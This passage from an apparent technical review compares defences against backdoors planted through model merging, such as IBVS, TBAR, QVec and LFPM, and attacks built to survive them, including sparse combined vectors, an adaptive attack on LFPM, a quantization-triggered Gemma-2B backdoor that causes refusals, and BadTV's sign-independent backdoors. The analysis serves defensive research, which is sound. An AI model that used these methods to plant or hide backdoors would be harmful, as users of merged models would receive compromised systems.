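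With ViT-B/32, transfer was strong between attacks that differed only in random seed or trigger position. It was weaker between attacks with different target classes or on different tasks. With ViT-L/14, changing the seed also weakened transfer, and Pawlak and colleagues again suspect that the trigger's size is the cause.

Given these results, a defender using IBVS can ignore the trigger's position but has to guess the target class and perhaps the task, and with 100 classes the guess will usually be wrong. Pawlak and colleagues don't say which target class they gave the defender's backdoor in the IBVS tests. If it was one of the attacker's classes, or a similar one, the tests would overstate how well the defence works. On CIFAR100 a similar class would be easy to pick by accident, since all five of the attacker's targets were aquatic mammals.

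Transfer also depends on which backdoor is added to which. Adding a small amount of a BadNets vector strengthened BadMerging, but adding a BadMerging vector did not strengthen BadNets. Vectors for smaller triggers strengthened attacks with larger triggers much more than the reverse. This held on CIFAR100 and ImageNet100, with triggers between 19 and 28 pixels wide.

A shared direction can't explain this asymmetry, because the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order. The type of trigger probably matters. An inherent trigger already pushes the base model towards the target class, so a little extra sensitivity to patches may be enough to make it work. An injected trigger does nothing until a model has learned that particular pattern. The asymmetry favours IBVS, which only needs a simple backdoor to affect an optimised one. Pawlak and colleagues confirmed that subtracting the white-square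 vector reverses the effect. Doing so in a single backdoored model lowered the ASR of an attack with an inherent trigger and slightly reduced the model's accuracy.

The experiments have a possible flaw similar to that of the cosines. If both vectors use the clean model the test starts from, the resulting weights are

$$(1 - \lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\,c + \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2$$

Adding the second backdoor vector therefore also subtracts some of the clean model. Clean fine-tuning removes much of the base model's weakness to inherent triggers. If the fine-tuning that produced the second backdoored model removed less of it, adding the vector would strengthen BadMerging even if the two backdoors had nothing in common. Adding the difference between two clean models would be a useful control, but Pawlak and colleagues don't report this test.

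### Triggers that need no backdoored model

Even if the two vectors match perfectly, subtraction might not stop the attack. It would leave a merge of clean models, and if the trigger works on that merge too, removing the attacker's backdoor can't bring the ASR below the clean merge's.

Pawlak and colleagues found that inherent triggers work even when all the merged models are clean. The triggers became less effective as more models for the same task were added, but hardly weakened in multi-task merges. This was because the other task vectors were almost orthogonal to the one for the attacker's task, so they did little to repair the base model's weakness on that task. An attacker could therefore exploit a merge of clean models without contributing a model to it.

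In the BadMerging experiments by Zhang and colleagues, discarding the malicious model would leave a merge of five clean models, on which the pattern still works almost every time. Removing only the backdoor part of that model would leave something like their merge of six clean models, on which the pattern works 18.2% of the time. When the target belongs to another contributor's task, even that contributor's clean model may be vulnerable, as the Cars196 model was in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

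IBVS could in principle go below the floor. If the defender's vector makes a model more sensitive to patches in general, subtracting enough of it might make the merged model less sensitive than a clean merge. Applying IBVS to an all-clean merge and testing the result with an inherent trigger would show whether this happens, but Pawlak and colleagues report no such test.

### Estimating the backdoor's direction from the model

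A defender who can measure the harmful direction in the suspect model doesn't need different backdoors to share a direction. Abdelraheem and colleagues' method, TBAR, measures the harmful direction using a set of triggered images.

Abdelraheem and colleagues merged a CIFAR100 model backdoored with BadMerging with clean models for other tasks, then applied TBAR to the result. With TIES merging, TBAR reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.92% to 0.05%, while clean accuracy fell only from 74.96% to 74.54%. With task arithmetic, the final ASR was 0.14%, and clean accuracy fell from 74.02% to 73.50%. They mention no trigger reconstruction in this test, so they presumably used the attacker's real trigger.

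This is strong evidence that backdoor and task weights are not too entangled for subtraction to work. The final ASR is also far below the 18.2% that Zhang and colleagues' trigger achieved on a fully clean merge, although the experiments aren't directly comparable. This is probably because TBAR measures whatever makes the merged model respond to the trigger, including the base model's own weakness, which a backdoor vector computed from two fine-tuned models omits.

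Abdelraheem and colleagues also tested whether a trigger vector works on models other than the one it came from. They estimated vectors from backdoored ImageNet-1K models and subtracted them from models trained on CIFAR100 or SUN397. The CIFAR100 models had the same trigger and target class as the ImageNet models, while the SUN397 models had the same trigger but a different target class. The figures are percentages.

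| Trigger | Model repaired | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | CIFAR100 | 99.93 | 0.02 | 88.82 | 84.59 |
| Square patch | SUN397 | 91.20 | 0.99 | 74.76 | 69.29 |
| Overlaid noise | CIFAR100 | 99.98 | 0.48 | 88.78 | 84.49 |
| Overlaid noise | SUN397 | 99.85 | 5.08 | 74.81 | 62.91 |
| Warping | CIFAR100 | 99.80 | 0.53 | 88.78 | 87.43 |
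| Warping | SUN397 | 99.80 | 1.72 | 74.91 | 73.84 |

This is better evidence for a shared direction than the cosines. The vector and the model under repair come from separate training runs, so a common clean model can't explain the result. Changing the target class made removal somewhat less complete and, with the noise trigger, lowered accuracy by 12 points, but the backdoor still largely disappeared. However, the experiment shows only that one trigger produces similar weight changes in different models, while IBVS relies on different triggers producing similar changes.

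The vectors may transfer well because they contain little besides the backdoor. When Abdelraheem and colleagues mixed clean images into the data used to estimate the vector, the trade-off between ASR and accuracy got worse. An IBVS vector is the difference between two complete fine-tuning runs, so it probably contains much more unrelated change.

They explain TBAR's success by "weight disentanglement", meaning that the clean part of the weight change affects only clean pictures and the trigger part affects only triggered ones. To test this, they compared a model containing both parts with models containing just one, and found that the predictions mostly agreed across a wide range of strengths. The test is partly circular, because they defined the clean part as whatever remained after subtracting enough of the trigger vector to bring the ASR to zero.

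### Estimating the direction without the trigger

If the trigger is unknown, Abdelraheem and colleagues reconstruct a substitute with DECREE, a method that searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model represent different pictures in nearly the same way. They then check which class the model assigns to pictures with this pattern, and use those pictures and that class to estimate the vector.

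They tested this on CLIP models that they had backdoored using 500,000 captioned images. On ViT-B/32, the attack success rate fell from 84.48% to 0.33% for the patch attack, from 99.67% to 0.90% for the noise attack and from 93.12% to 0.64% for the warping attack. Accuracy fell by 1.4, 5.8 and 4.5 points respectively. On ViT-L/14, the patch attack still succeeded 15.28% of the time.

The real trigger kept weakening after the substitute stopped working, so Abdelraheem and colleagues increased the subtraction strength for about ten more steps, as long as accuracy stayed above a set limit. The two triggers' directions evidently overlapped but were not identical.

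DECREE cannot detect BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its patch, so Abdelraheem and colleagues had no substitute trigger for it and report no result for that setting. With the real trigger, TBAR reduced BadCLIP's ASR on ViT-L/14 from 99.97% to 0.14% and lowered accuracy by about two points. Subtraction therefore works on this backdoor if the defender can find the trigger. BadMerging also optimises its patch, so a defender who doesn't know its trigger may have the same problem. An attacker can also target the arithmetic itself. *BadTV* (2026) describes a backdoor built to survive both adding and subtracting task vectors.

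In one unusual case, the defender can compute a harmful direction without any trigger. Quantization rounds a model's weights to a small set of values to save memory, and some attackers train backdoors that become active only after this rounding. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, proposed a defence called QVec. The defender quantizes the model once, takes the quantized weights minus the original ones as the harmful vector, and subtracts a multiple of it from the original before quantizing again:

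$$\delta = Q(W) - W, \qquad W' = W - \alpha\delta, \qquad \text{deployed model} = Q(W')$$

For example, suppose weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1. A weight of 0.34 rounds to 0.3, so δ is −0.04. With α = 0.3, the defender changes the weight to 0.352, which rounds to 0.4. A weight of 0.31 would become 0.313 and still round to 0.3. If the rounding grid stays the same, QVec therefore changes the rounded values only of weights that were close to the midpoint between two grid values.

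On CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights, QVec reduced one attack's success rate from 98.24% to 0.14%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.23% to 88.83%. In an 8-bit version of the language model Gemma-2B, it reduced the rate at which the attacker's keyword appeared from 92.9% to 0.07%, the same rate as before quantization. QVec was less reliable with 4-bit weights. A backdoor that made Gemma-2B refuse ordinary requests still caused refusals 10.3% of the time, compared with 60.7% without the defence and 2.4% before quantization. In one image test, no value of α met the stricter of two accuracy limits, so the model went undefended.

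Yang, Tsai and Yu also ran a kind of control that is missing for IBVS, shuffling the values of δ within each layer to change the vector's direction but not its length. The real vector worked best at α between 0.2 and 0.4, while the shuffled one reached its lowest ASR at about 0.8. Direction clearly matters, but changes in no particular direction sometimes worked too. Random noise suppressed the Gemma keyword as well as QVec did in both 4-bit formats, but it left one 4-bit image attack with a success rate of 97.33%.

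QVec works because the defender has two versions of the same model, one with the backdoor inactive and one with it active, and can subtract one from the other. Someone merging models doesn't have both versions. The backdoor is usually active in the contributed model from the start, and Yang, Tsai and Yu don't claim that QVec removes such backdoors.

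## Why two studies disagree about clean accuracy

Subtracting a poorly matched backdoor vector lowers clean accuracy. Two teams have measured this drop for IBVS, with very different results. Pawlak and colleagues found a drop of about one point or less, while Zhu and colleagues, who used IBVS as a baseline for LFPM, found a drop of almost 21 points in their main experiment. Yet IBVS weakened BadMerging by a similar amount in both studies, reducing the ASR by 33 points in Pawlak and colleagues' ImageNet100 merge and by 34 points in Zhu and colleagues' main merge.

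### How the two experiments differ

Both teams mainly used the ViT-B/32 encoder and merged models by task arithmetic, but little else was the same.

| | Pawlak and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models merged | Ten, all for one task | Six, each for a different task |
| Merging coefficient | 0.1 | Not stated |
| Attacks | BadMerging | BadMerging and LoBAM |
| Attacker's target class | In the attacker's own task | In another contributor's task |
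| Dataset for the defender's vector | Not stated | ImageNet-1K |
| Subtraction strength | 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy figure | Accuracy on the one shared task | Mean accuracy over six tasks |
| Accuracy before IBVS | 89.74% (CIFAR100), 85.91% (ImageNet100) | 63.62% (BadMerging), 58.36% (LoBAM) |

Averaging over six tasks makes damage to any one task look smaller, so it can't explain why the six-task loss is larger. A mean loss of 21 points over six tasks is about 125 points in total, so more than one dataset must have lost accuracy, since each can lose at most 100. The six-task model also started from a lower accuracy, which makes its loss larger in relative terms. It gave a third fewer correct answers after IBVS, while the ten-model CIFAR100 merge gave less than 1% fewer.

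Zhu and colleagues don't seem to have started from an unusually poor merge. Pawlak and colleagues merged models for the same six tasks, including a BadMerging model, and their merge had a mean accuracy of 66.99%, about three points higher than Zhu and colleagues' merge. They report no IBVS result for it, though one would have allowed a direct comparison.

The strengths are also very different. Zhu and colleagues write the defence as

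$$\Delta\theta_m' = \Delta\theta_m - \lambda_{\text{IBVS}}\,(V_b - V_c)$$

where $V_b$ and $V_c$ are the task vectors of the defender's backdoored and clean models, so their difference is the defender's backdoor vector. The merged task vector $\Delta\theta_m$ already includes the merging coefficients, so those coefficients don't shrink the subtraction. If Pawlak and colleagues applied their strength in the same way, 2.0 is four times the highest value they tried. If their merging coefficient of 0.1 also scaled the subtraction, it is forty times as high.

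### What IBVS did in six-task merges

Zhu and colleagues tested IBVS on three groups of six tasks. In the main group, the attacker had a CIFAR-100 model and the target class was in Cars196. The second group kept that target, but the attacker had a CIFAR-10 model. In the third, the attacker had a model for house numbers (SVHN) and targeted CIFAR-10. They also tested a merge with two independent attackers and one with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder. Target ASR is the ASR on the task that contains the target class.

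| Merge and attack | Target ASR (%) | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group, BadMerging | 98.42 → 64.18 | 63.62 → 42.85 | 20.77 |
| Main group, LoBAM | 86.12 → 8.56 | 58.36 → 38.77 | 19.59 |
| Second group, BadMerging | 94.85 → 69.53 | 71.94 → 59.96 | 11.98 |
| Second group, LoBAM | 92.66 → 19.87 | 65.43 → 62.34 | 3.09 |
| Third group, BadMerging | 100.00 → 32.92 | 82.10 → 61.84 | 20.26 |
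| Third group, LoBAM | 99.81 → 9.11 | 69.12 → 63.02 | 6.10 |
| Two attackers, BadMerging | 91.90 → 42.94 | 68.99 → 50.11 | 18.88 |
| Main group, BadMerging, ViT-L/14 | 85.01 → 90.26 | 64.98 → 58.68 | 6.30 |

IBVS did much better against LoBAM than against BadMerging. In the third group, it reduced LoBAM's ASR to 9.11%, about the rate for a clean CIFAR-10 model (10.14%), and lowered accuracy by six points. That makes it a usable defence, with a slightly lower ASR than LFPM (10.60%). Every defence in the LoBAM tests used low-rank adapters, so the defender's vector had the same restricted form as the attacker's. This may have increased the overlap between the two vectors, but nobody has measured it.

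IBVS did worst on ViT-L/14, where the subtraction lowered accuracy and the attack became more successful. Pawlak and colleagues couldn't have found this in their own ViT-L/14 tests, because ordinary BadMerging failed there even without a defence.

With two attackers, the ASR fell from 94.34% to 19.16% on CIFAR-10 but only from 89.46% to 66.72% on Cars196, a difference the average doesn't show. The attacker probably didn't cause all of the remaining ASR on Cars196, since the honest Cars196 model had an ASR of 79.31% on its own. In all the ViT-B/32 merges in the table that targeted Cars196, IBVS reduced the ASR below the honest model's level, so it probably weakened something besides the attacker's backdoor. For CIFAR-10 under BadMerging, IBVS didn't reduce the ASR below the honest model's level, which was only 10.56%.

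Pawlak and colleagues tested IBVS only with task arithmetic, and no one has reported how it works with other merging rules. Zhu and colleagues tried simple averaging, TIES and DELLA, but only with LFPM.

### Damage by task, and non-target ASR

The damage varied widely between tasks. The table gives figures for the main group in per cent, before and after IBVS.

| Task | Accuracy, BadMerging | Accuracy, LoBAM | Non-target ASR, LoBAM |
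|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 (attacker's task) | 68.03 → 36.87 | 64.48 → 37.28 | 53.65 → 31.99 |
| Cars196 (target task) | 58.11 → 44.75 | 56.78 → 40.35 | – |
| SUN397 | 65.03 → 56.44 | 63.32 → 47.20 | 71.15 → 59.42 |
| EuroSAT | 62.16 → 22.53 | 44.48 → 24.40 | 39.72 → 59.25 |
| GTSRB | 43.05 → 16.66 | 33.88 → 11.67 | 90.44 → 78.70 |
| Pets | 85.39 → 79.85 | 87.27 → 71.76 | 40.09 → 34.36 |
| Mean | 63.62 → 42.85 | 58.36 → 38.77 | 59.01 → 52.74 |

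Under LoBAM, the merged model lost about two thirds of its correct answers on traffic signs (GTSRB) but less than a fifth on Pets. Someone who saw only the Pets result might accept the defence, even though the model would be too inaccurate for reading traffic signs.

Non-target ASR measures how the trigger affects tasks the attacker didn't aim at. It is the share of pictures from those tasks for which adding the trigger changes the model's prediction:

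$$\text{ASR}_N = P\big(f(x) \neq f(x_b)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a clean picture and $x_b$ is the same picture with the trigger. The metric counts any change in the model's answer, even from one wrong answer to another. Despite its name, it is closer to a measure of how unstable the model is than of how often an attack succeeds. A low value is not always good, since a broken model that gives the same answer to every picture would score zero.

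This explains how IBVS could reduce LoBAM's target ASR by about 78 points but the mean non-target ASR by only six points. Subtraction may stop the trigger from making the model predict one particular car while leaving the model sensitive to patches. It may also lower the model's confidence in its predictions, so that any patch can change them. Something like this seems to have happened on EuroSAT, where non-target ASR rose by almost 20 points as accuracy fell by 20. The improvement on CIFAR100, the attacker's own task, accounts for most of the fall in the mean. Across the other four tasks, non-target ASR fell only from 60.35% to 57.93%.

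Testing a harmless patch of the same size would help separate these effects. If it changed the defended model's predictions as often as the trigger does, the remaining non-target ASR would reflect general fragility rather than a surviving backdoor.

### Whether other models repair the damage

Pawlak and colleagues suggest that clean task vectors offset the lost accuracy. This explanation fits their ten-model merges, where nine honest contributors have learned the same task. It fits six-task merges much less well, because each task has only one contributor.

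A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose every task vector has length 1, and so does the defender's backdoor vector. The average of ten same-task vectors has length about 0.77, so subtracting half a backdoor vector, with length 0.5, is a smaller change than the contributors' combined change. Six nearly unrelated vectors, each scaled to length 0.2, add up to a change of length 0.54. Subtracting two backdoor vectors is a change of length 2, almost four times as large.

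Even at a strength of 0.5, the subtracted vector would be two and a half times as long as any one task's contribution to the six-task merge, so multi-task merging is likely to suffer some extra damage at any given strength. But the lack of same-task partners can't be the whole explanation, because IBVS lost only 3 points under LoBAM in the second group, whose six models also had no same-task partners.

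### Whether the subtraction was too strong

The best evidence that the subtraction was too strong comes from tasks that appear in more than one of the BadMerging experiments. The accuracies below are percentages, again before and after IBVS.

| Task | Main group | Second group | Third group | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 85.39 → 79.85 | 81.43 → 80.21 | 84.38 → 80.40 | 86.01 → 80.10 |
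| SUN397 | 65.03 → 56.44 | 63.65 → 56.62 | – | 65.36 → 56.52 |
| Cars196 | 58.11 → 44.75 | 46.07 → 44.90 | – | 54.69 → 44.38 |
| SVHN | – | 49.14 → 11.74 | 79.19 → 12.65 | 32.56 → 10.47 |

The subtraction reduced the variation in Cars196 accuracy across different merges from 12 points to half a point. SVHN accuracy, which had ranged from 33% to 79%, fell close to the level of random guessing among ten digits. After IBVS, the choice of contributed models therefore hardly affected accuracy. The formula leaves their contributions at full size, so either the subtracted vector was large enough to outweigh them or the implementation shrank them in some way the formula doesn't show.

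The single-task results also roughly indicate the effect of a higher strength alone. As the strength rose from 0.3 (with the white square) to 0.5, the accuracy loss grew from 0.16 to 0.68 points on CIFAR100 and from 0.38 to 0.71 on ImageNet100. A power law fitted to each pair of losses gives a loss at strength 2.0 of about 34 points on CIFAR100 but only about 4 on ImageNet100. These figures extend too far beyond two measurements to be forecasts, but a loss of 20 points at that strength wouldn't be surprising even in a single-task merge.

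Strengths aren't fully comparable between the papers, because a strength of 2.0 has more effect with a longer vector, and neither team reports its vector's length. Zhu and colleagues made theirs from ImageNet-1K, and the long running time they report for IBVS suggests they trained on far more than the 10,000 images they used for LFPM. More training usually moves weights further, so their vector may well have been longer than the other team's.

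A lower strength would probably have preserved accuracy, but it would presumably also have left more of the attack in place. Even at 2.0, BadMerging still had an ASR of 64% in the main group. Zhu and colleagues say they chose 2.0 after tuning, as a favourable balance between removing the backdoor and keeping accuracy, but they don't publish the results for other strengths. The defence reduced accuracy and still left much of the backdoor in place, as one would expect if the defender's vector overlapped poorly with the attacker's.

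Strength doesn't explain everything either. Under LoBAM, Cars196 accuracy fell by 16 points in the main group and by less than one point in the second, although the paper gives the same strength and source dataset for both. The undefended model was less accurate on Cars196 in the second group than in the main group, but the defended model was more accurate (46.73% against 40.35%). Some other condition must have differed between the two runs.

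### Whether the defender's dataset matters

The accuracy losses under BadMerging suggest another cause, because they were larger on images unlike those in ImageNet. Pets lost between 1 and 6 points, and STL-10, a set of everyday animals and vehicles, lost about 2.5. House numbers lost up to 67 points and satellite images 40. ImageNet has many photographs like those in Pets and STL-10 but little that looks like the other two.

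The defender trains both the clean and the backdoored model to classify ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, so subtracting the difference between them should have little effect on such pictures. Nothing in the training makes the two models give the same predictions for house numbers, so the subtraction can change those predictions in arbitrary ways. CIFAR-10 doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because accuracy on it fell by 20 to 26 points even though it also shows everyday objects. Its pictures are tiny and blurred, which may make them less like ImageNet pictures despite the similar subjects.

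If this is right, the dataset missing from the table of designs matters a great deal. If Pawlak and colleagues made their vector from the same dataset as the models they merged, they chose the case in which subtraction harms accuracy least. But a defender with a six-task merge can't match all six datasets with one vector.

### Whether the competing method biased the test

Zhu and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had a reason to want IBVS to do badly. As far as the paper shows, they also tuned the two methods unequally. LFPM used a mixing coefficient of 0.5 for BadMerging and 0.8 for LoBAM, while IBVS used a strength of 2.0 throughout. A separate strength for LoBAM might have helped. In the main group, IBVS reduced that attack's ASR to 8.56%, far below the 54.33% of a benign Cars196 model, so it could have given up some protection to gain accuracy.

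This weakens the comparison but isn't evidence of bad faith. Zhu and colleagues tuned the baseline and point out the one case in which it beat their method. Pawlak and colleagues had the opposite incentive, and they published IBVS results only for single-task merges, where accuracy is easier to preserve.

The data best support the view that the subtraction was too large relative to what the contributors supplied, and that a vector made from ImageNet was especially harmful to tasks unlike ImageNet. The lack of same-task partners probably made both problems worse. The single-task losses of a point or less are therefore a poor guide to multi-task merging, but the loss from using IBVS there won't necessarily be 21 points.

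### An experiment that would decide

A fair test would use the same defence vectors in both kinds of merge. A team could build a merge of ten CIFAR100 models and a six-task merge that includes one of them, with the same attacker in each. They would make one white-square vector from CIFAR100 and another from ImageNet-1K, scale both to the same length, and subtract each from both merges at strengths from 0.1 to 2.0. Comparing accuracy on CIFAR100 alone would remove the difference in averaging.

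If same-task partners repair the damage, the ten-model merge should lose much less accuracy than the six-task merge at every strength. Each benign CIFAR100 model added to the six-task merge should also reduce the loss, with the total of the coefficients held fixed. If strength is the main cause, both merges should be fairly accurate at a strength of 0.5 and inaccurate at 2.0. If the dataset is the cause, the ImageNet vector should reduce accuracy more than the CIFAR100 vector does, even in the ten-model merge.

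The team should also compare the merges at equal ASR, because a small accuracy loss means little if the attack still works. Testing a random vector of the same length would show how much of either effect depends on the backdoor's direction. As a quick first step, Pawlak and colleagues could subtract their existing vector at 0.5 from their undefended six-task merge and report the accuracy for each task.

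## Attackers who prepare for the defence

BadMerging and LoBAM were designed to survive merging, without accounting for defences. Attackers can also plan for published defences, or build a stronger backdoor without any particular defence in mind. In tests against both kinds of attack, averaging and subtraction did much worse than against ordinary attacks.

### A stronger backdoor made from several

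In the paper that proposed IBVS, Pawlak and colleagues also describe a stronger attack, in which the attacker still contributes only one model. It combines several backdoor vectors into one and keeps only the weight changes that have the same sign in all of them. Changes whose sign differs between vectors are probably noise, so what remains should be mostly backdoor. They call the result a sparse backdoor vector (SBV) because many of its entries are zero.

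The table shows how the combined vectors fared in undefended averages of ten same-task models. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Encoder and dataset | BadNets, single | BadNets, combined | BadMerging, single | BadMerging, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR100 | 0.20 | 12.23 | 27.29 | 97.21 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet100 | 0.26 | 29.45 | 84.01 | 99.99 |
| ViT-L/14, CIFAR100 | 0.09 | 17.06 | 0.10 | 32.21 |
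| ViT-L/14, ImageNet100 | 0.11 | 81.86 | 0.27 | 94.10 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR100 | 1.06 | 100.00 | 11.03 | 100.00 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet100 | 0.16 | 99.52 | 3.97 | 99.99 |

Averaging is not safe against the combined vectors, although it had seemed safe with ViT-L/14 and ConvNeXt, and against BadNets with any encoder. Clean accuracy changed by less than half a point in all of these merges, so a defender who checked only accuracy would not notice the backdoor.

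Agreement in sign explains most of the gain in attack success rate (ASR). When Pawlak and colleagues averaged the BadMerging vectors on ViT-B/32 and kept every weight, the ASR on CIFAR100 was 27.56%, about the same as for a single vector. Keeping only the weights that agreed in sign gave 97.21%, while keeping the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 35.93%.

Adding more models still helps against a strengthened BadNets attack on ViT-B/32. Its ASR was 100% on both datasets with six same-task models and λ = 0.2, but fell to the 12.23% and 29.45% in the table with ten models and λ = 0.1. The same change barely weakened the strengthened BadMerging attack. TIES, the merging rule that resolves sign conflicts, didn't help against BadMerging either, since the attack's ASR with ten models was above 99.9% on both datasets.

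### Subtraction against combined vectors

Pawlak and colleagues tested IBVS against the same attack. On ViT-B/32 at a subtraction strength of 0.3, the ASR on CIFAR100 fell from 97.21% to 94.69% when the defender used a white square as the trigger, and to 89.21% with the BadNets pattern. On ImageNet100 it stayed above 99.8% with either trigger. Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.4 points, similar to the loss when defending against ordinary BadMerging, where IBVS gives much more protection.

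These small drops may understate how much the subtraction weakens the backdoor. If the trigger raises the target class's score far above the others, the subtraction can remove much of that lead and the model will still predict the target class, so the result is the same for the person using it.

At a strength of 0.5, the effect depends on how many vectors the attacker combined. The figures are again attack success rates on ViT-B/32.

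| Vectors combined | CIFAR100, no defence | CIFAR100, IBVS | ImageNet100, no defence | ImageNet100, IBVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary BadMerging) | 27.29 | 11.10 | 84.01 | 50.74 |
| 2 | 55.09 | 26.17 | 98.22 | 84.45 |
| 3 | 79.68 | 47.09 | 99.71 | 96.42 |
| 4 | 91.95 | 64.91 | 99.93 | 99.09 |
| 5 | 97.21 | – | 99.99 | – |

Combining two vectors is enough to cancel the benefit of IBVS. On both datasets, the defended merge then has almost the same ASR as an undefended merge attacked with one vector (26.17% against 27.29%, and 84.45% against 84.01%). With more vectors, the attack succeeds more often against the defended merge than ordinary BadMerging does against an undefended one.

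The five-vector IBVS results are missing here because the published ones are unreliable. In Pawlak and colleagues' table, the defended rows for four and five vectors are identical, including the standard deviations, which is almost certainly a copying error. The figures of 64.91% and 99.09% fit the trend from one to three vectors, which suggests that they belong to the four-vector row, but they could be the five-vector results.

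Subtraction probably fails because combining vectors enlarges the backdoor component, so the defender has to subtract more to remove it. In the earlier invented example, the merge contained 0.1 of the attacker's vector, the cosine between the attacker's and defender's vectors was 0.2, and removing the backdoor component took a strength of 0.5. If combining vectors triples the component to 0.3, removing it takes a strength of 1.5, and the unrelated change to the weights grows from 0.49 to 1.47. If the defender keeps the strength at 0.5, a component of 0.2 remains, twice what the ordinary attack had before any subtraction. Pawlak and colleagues don't report the lengths of the vectors or the cosines between combined vectors and the defender's, so this explanation is untested.

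With the other two encoders, the defence's effect ranged from stopping the attack almost completely (ViT-L/14 on CIFAR100) to barely weakening it (ConvNeXt on CIFAR100). These tests used a strength of 0.5 and five combined vectors.

| Encoder and dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, IBVS | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, IBVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, CIFAR100 | 32.21 ± 18.17 | 1.06 ± 0.93 | 93.42 | 92.47 |
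| ViT-L/14, ImageNet100 | 94.10 ± 5.08 | 56.79 ± 18.42 | 91.01 | 90.89 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR100 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 96.99 ± 3.62 | 90.76 | 90.13 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet100 | 99.99 ± 0.01 | 72.98 ± 23.77 | 88.53 | 88.37 |

The first row is the best result for IBVS in any single-task merge. The subtraction cut the attack's success rate from about a third to about 1% and lowered accuracy by one point. But with the same encoder on ImageNet100, more than half of the triggered pictures were still classified as the attacker's class. The ConvNeXt results vary so much on ImageNet100 that the defence must have worked well for some target classes and hardly at all for others.

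### An attack designed around LFPM

Pawlak and colleagues built sparse backdoor vectors, which are stronger than ordinary ones, to survive merging in general rather than to defeat a particular defence. Zhu and colleagues designed an attack to get past their own defence, LFPM, which trains a counter-vector against a stand-in for the trigger.

LFPM relies on telling harmful features from ordinary ones, and on training at many points along a path between the backdoored merge and the new model. The adaptive attack targets both steps. It makes the features of triggered pictures resemble those of clean pictures from the target class, so the two are harder to separate. It also trains the backdoor to keep working when its features are mixed with clean ones, as they are during LFPM's training.

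Zhu and colleagues repeated their main six-task experiment with this attack, again aiming at a class in Cars196.

| Defence | Target ASR, BadMerging (%) | Target ASR, adaptive attack (%) | Mean clean accuracy, BadMerging (%) | Mean clean accuracy, adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.42 | 99.96 | 63.62 | 62.69 |
| IBVS | 64.18 | 80.06 | 42.85 | 44.01 |
| SAU | 63.00 | 99.20 | 47.00 | 54.92 |
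| SAM | 10.03 | 32.30 | 40.55 | 41.11 |
| PAM | 4.42 | 18.14 | 46.72 | 49.09 |
| LFPM | 0.49 | 2.38 | 58.67 | 57.09 |

Every defence did worse. SAU lowered the ASR by less than a point and still reduced accuracy by almost eight points. SAM and PAM kept some of their effect, but PAM's ASR rose to 18% from the 4% that had made it look like a reasonable alternative to LFPM.

IBVS brought the ASR below the honest Cars196 model's 79.31% against ordinary BadMerging, but not against the adaptive attack, even though it still lowered accuracy by about 19 points. The attacker trained the contributed model differently in the two experiments. The trigger pattern was probably the same, because the honest models responded to it at exactly the same rates in both.

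LFPM was by far the most robust defence. Its ASR rose almost fivefold, but from a very low base, and its accuracy loss grew only from 5.0 to 5.6 points. With LFPM, the trigger changed slightly fewer predictions on the other five tasks than before (8.33%, down from 9.85%), whereas in the undefended merge that share rose from 69.64% to 87.12%.

The obvious weakness of this test is that LFPM's own developers designed the attack, and they had no incentive to find one that would defeat their method. They report only one version, on one group of tasks, without standard deviations, and they tried it only with full fine-tuning, not with the low-rank adapters that LoBAM uses. The attack was clearly a serious one, since it made every rival defence much less effective. But Zhu and colleagues present it as a general benchmark that is not specific to LFPM, and an outside team that kept revising its attack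 against LFPM alone might do better. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that future adaptive attacks may arise.

The LFPM paper attributes the defence's resilience to the gradients it takes from the backdoored merge during training. An ablation with ordinary BadMerging partly supports this, because removing those gradients and the averaging along the path together greatly weakened the defence. The paper reports no such ablation for the adaptive attack, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

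### Several malicious contributors

Both teams' threat models assume one attacker, but someone who collects many models from public repositories could easily pick up two backdoored ones. Zhu and colleagues also tested this case. One attacker contributed a CIFAR-100 model and targeted Cars196, the other contributed a house-number (SVHN) model and targeted CIFAR-10, and the remaining contributors were honest.

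| Defence | ASR on Cars196 (%) | ASR on CIFAR-10 (%) | Mean clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.46 | 94.34 | 68.99 |
| IBVS | 66.72 | 19.16 | 50.11 |
| SAU | 58.45 | 96.06 | 56.15 |
| SAM | 13.77 | 24.24 | 51.65 |
| PAM | 10.03 | 19.18 | 56.69 |
| LFPM | 0.68 | 9.84 | 67.70 |
| Honest model for the target task, used alone | 79.31 | 10.56 | – |

Both attacks worked in the same merge, so they evidently didn't cancel each other, as the five language-model backdoors did when Arora and colleagues averaged the models. LFPM removed both with one counter-vector, trained against one stand-in trigger, and reduced accuracy by only 1.3 points. This suggests that LFPM makes the model less sensitive to patches in general and does not depend on finding a particular trigger. However, both attackers used BadMerging, so the two backdoors were of the same kind. Two very different triggers might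 be harder to cover with one stand-in.

Zhu and colleagues tested only independent attackers with different targets. Two attackers who contribute the same backdoor would be harder to defend against with averaging or subtraction, and a defender using IBVS would have to subtract twice as much to remove it. The strengthened BadNets attack shows roughly how much doubling can matter. Its ASR on CIFAR100 was 12.23% at λ = 0.1 and 100% at λ = 0.2, though those merges also contained different numbers of clean models.

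### Backdoors that work with either sign

Some people download a task vector and subtract it from a model to make the model forget the task. An ordinary backdoor works only if they add the vector, because subtracting it also reverses the backdoor. Subtracting a vector from an untrusted source might therefore seem safe.

*BadTV* challenges this assumption with a task vector that contains two independent backdoors, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. Adding the vector activates one backdoor and reverses the other, and subtracting it does the opposite, so one backdoor is active whichever operation the user chooses.

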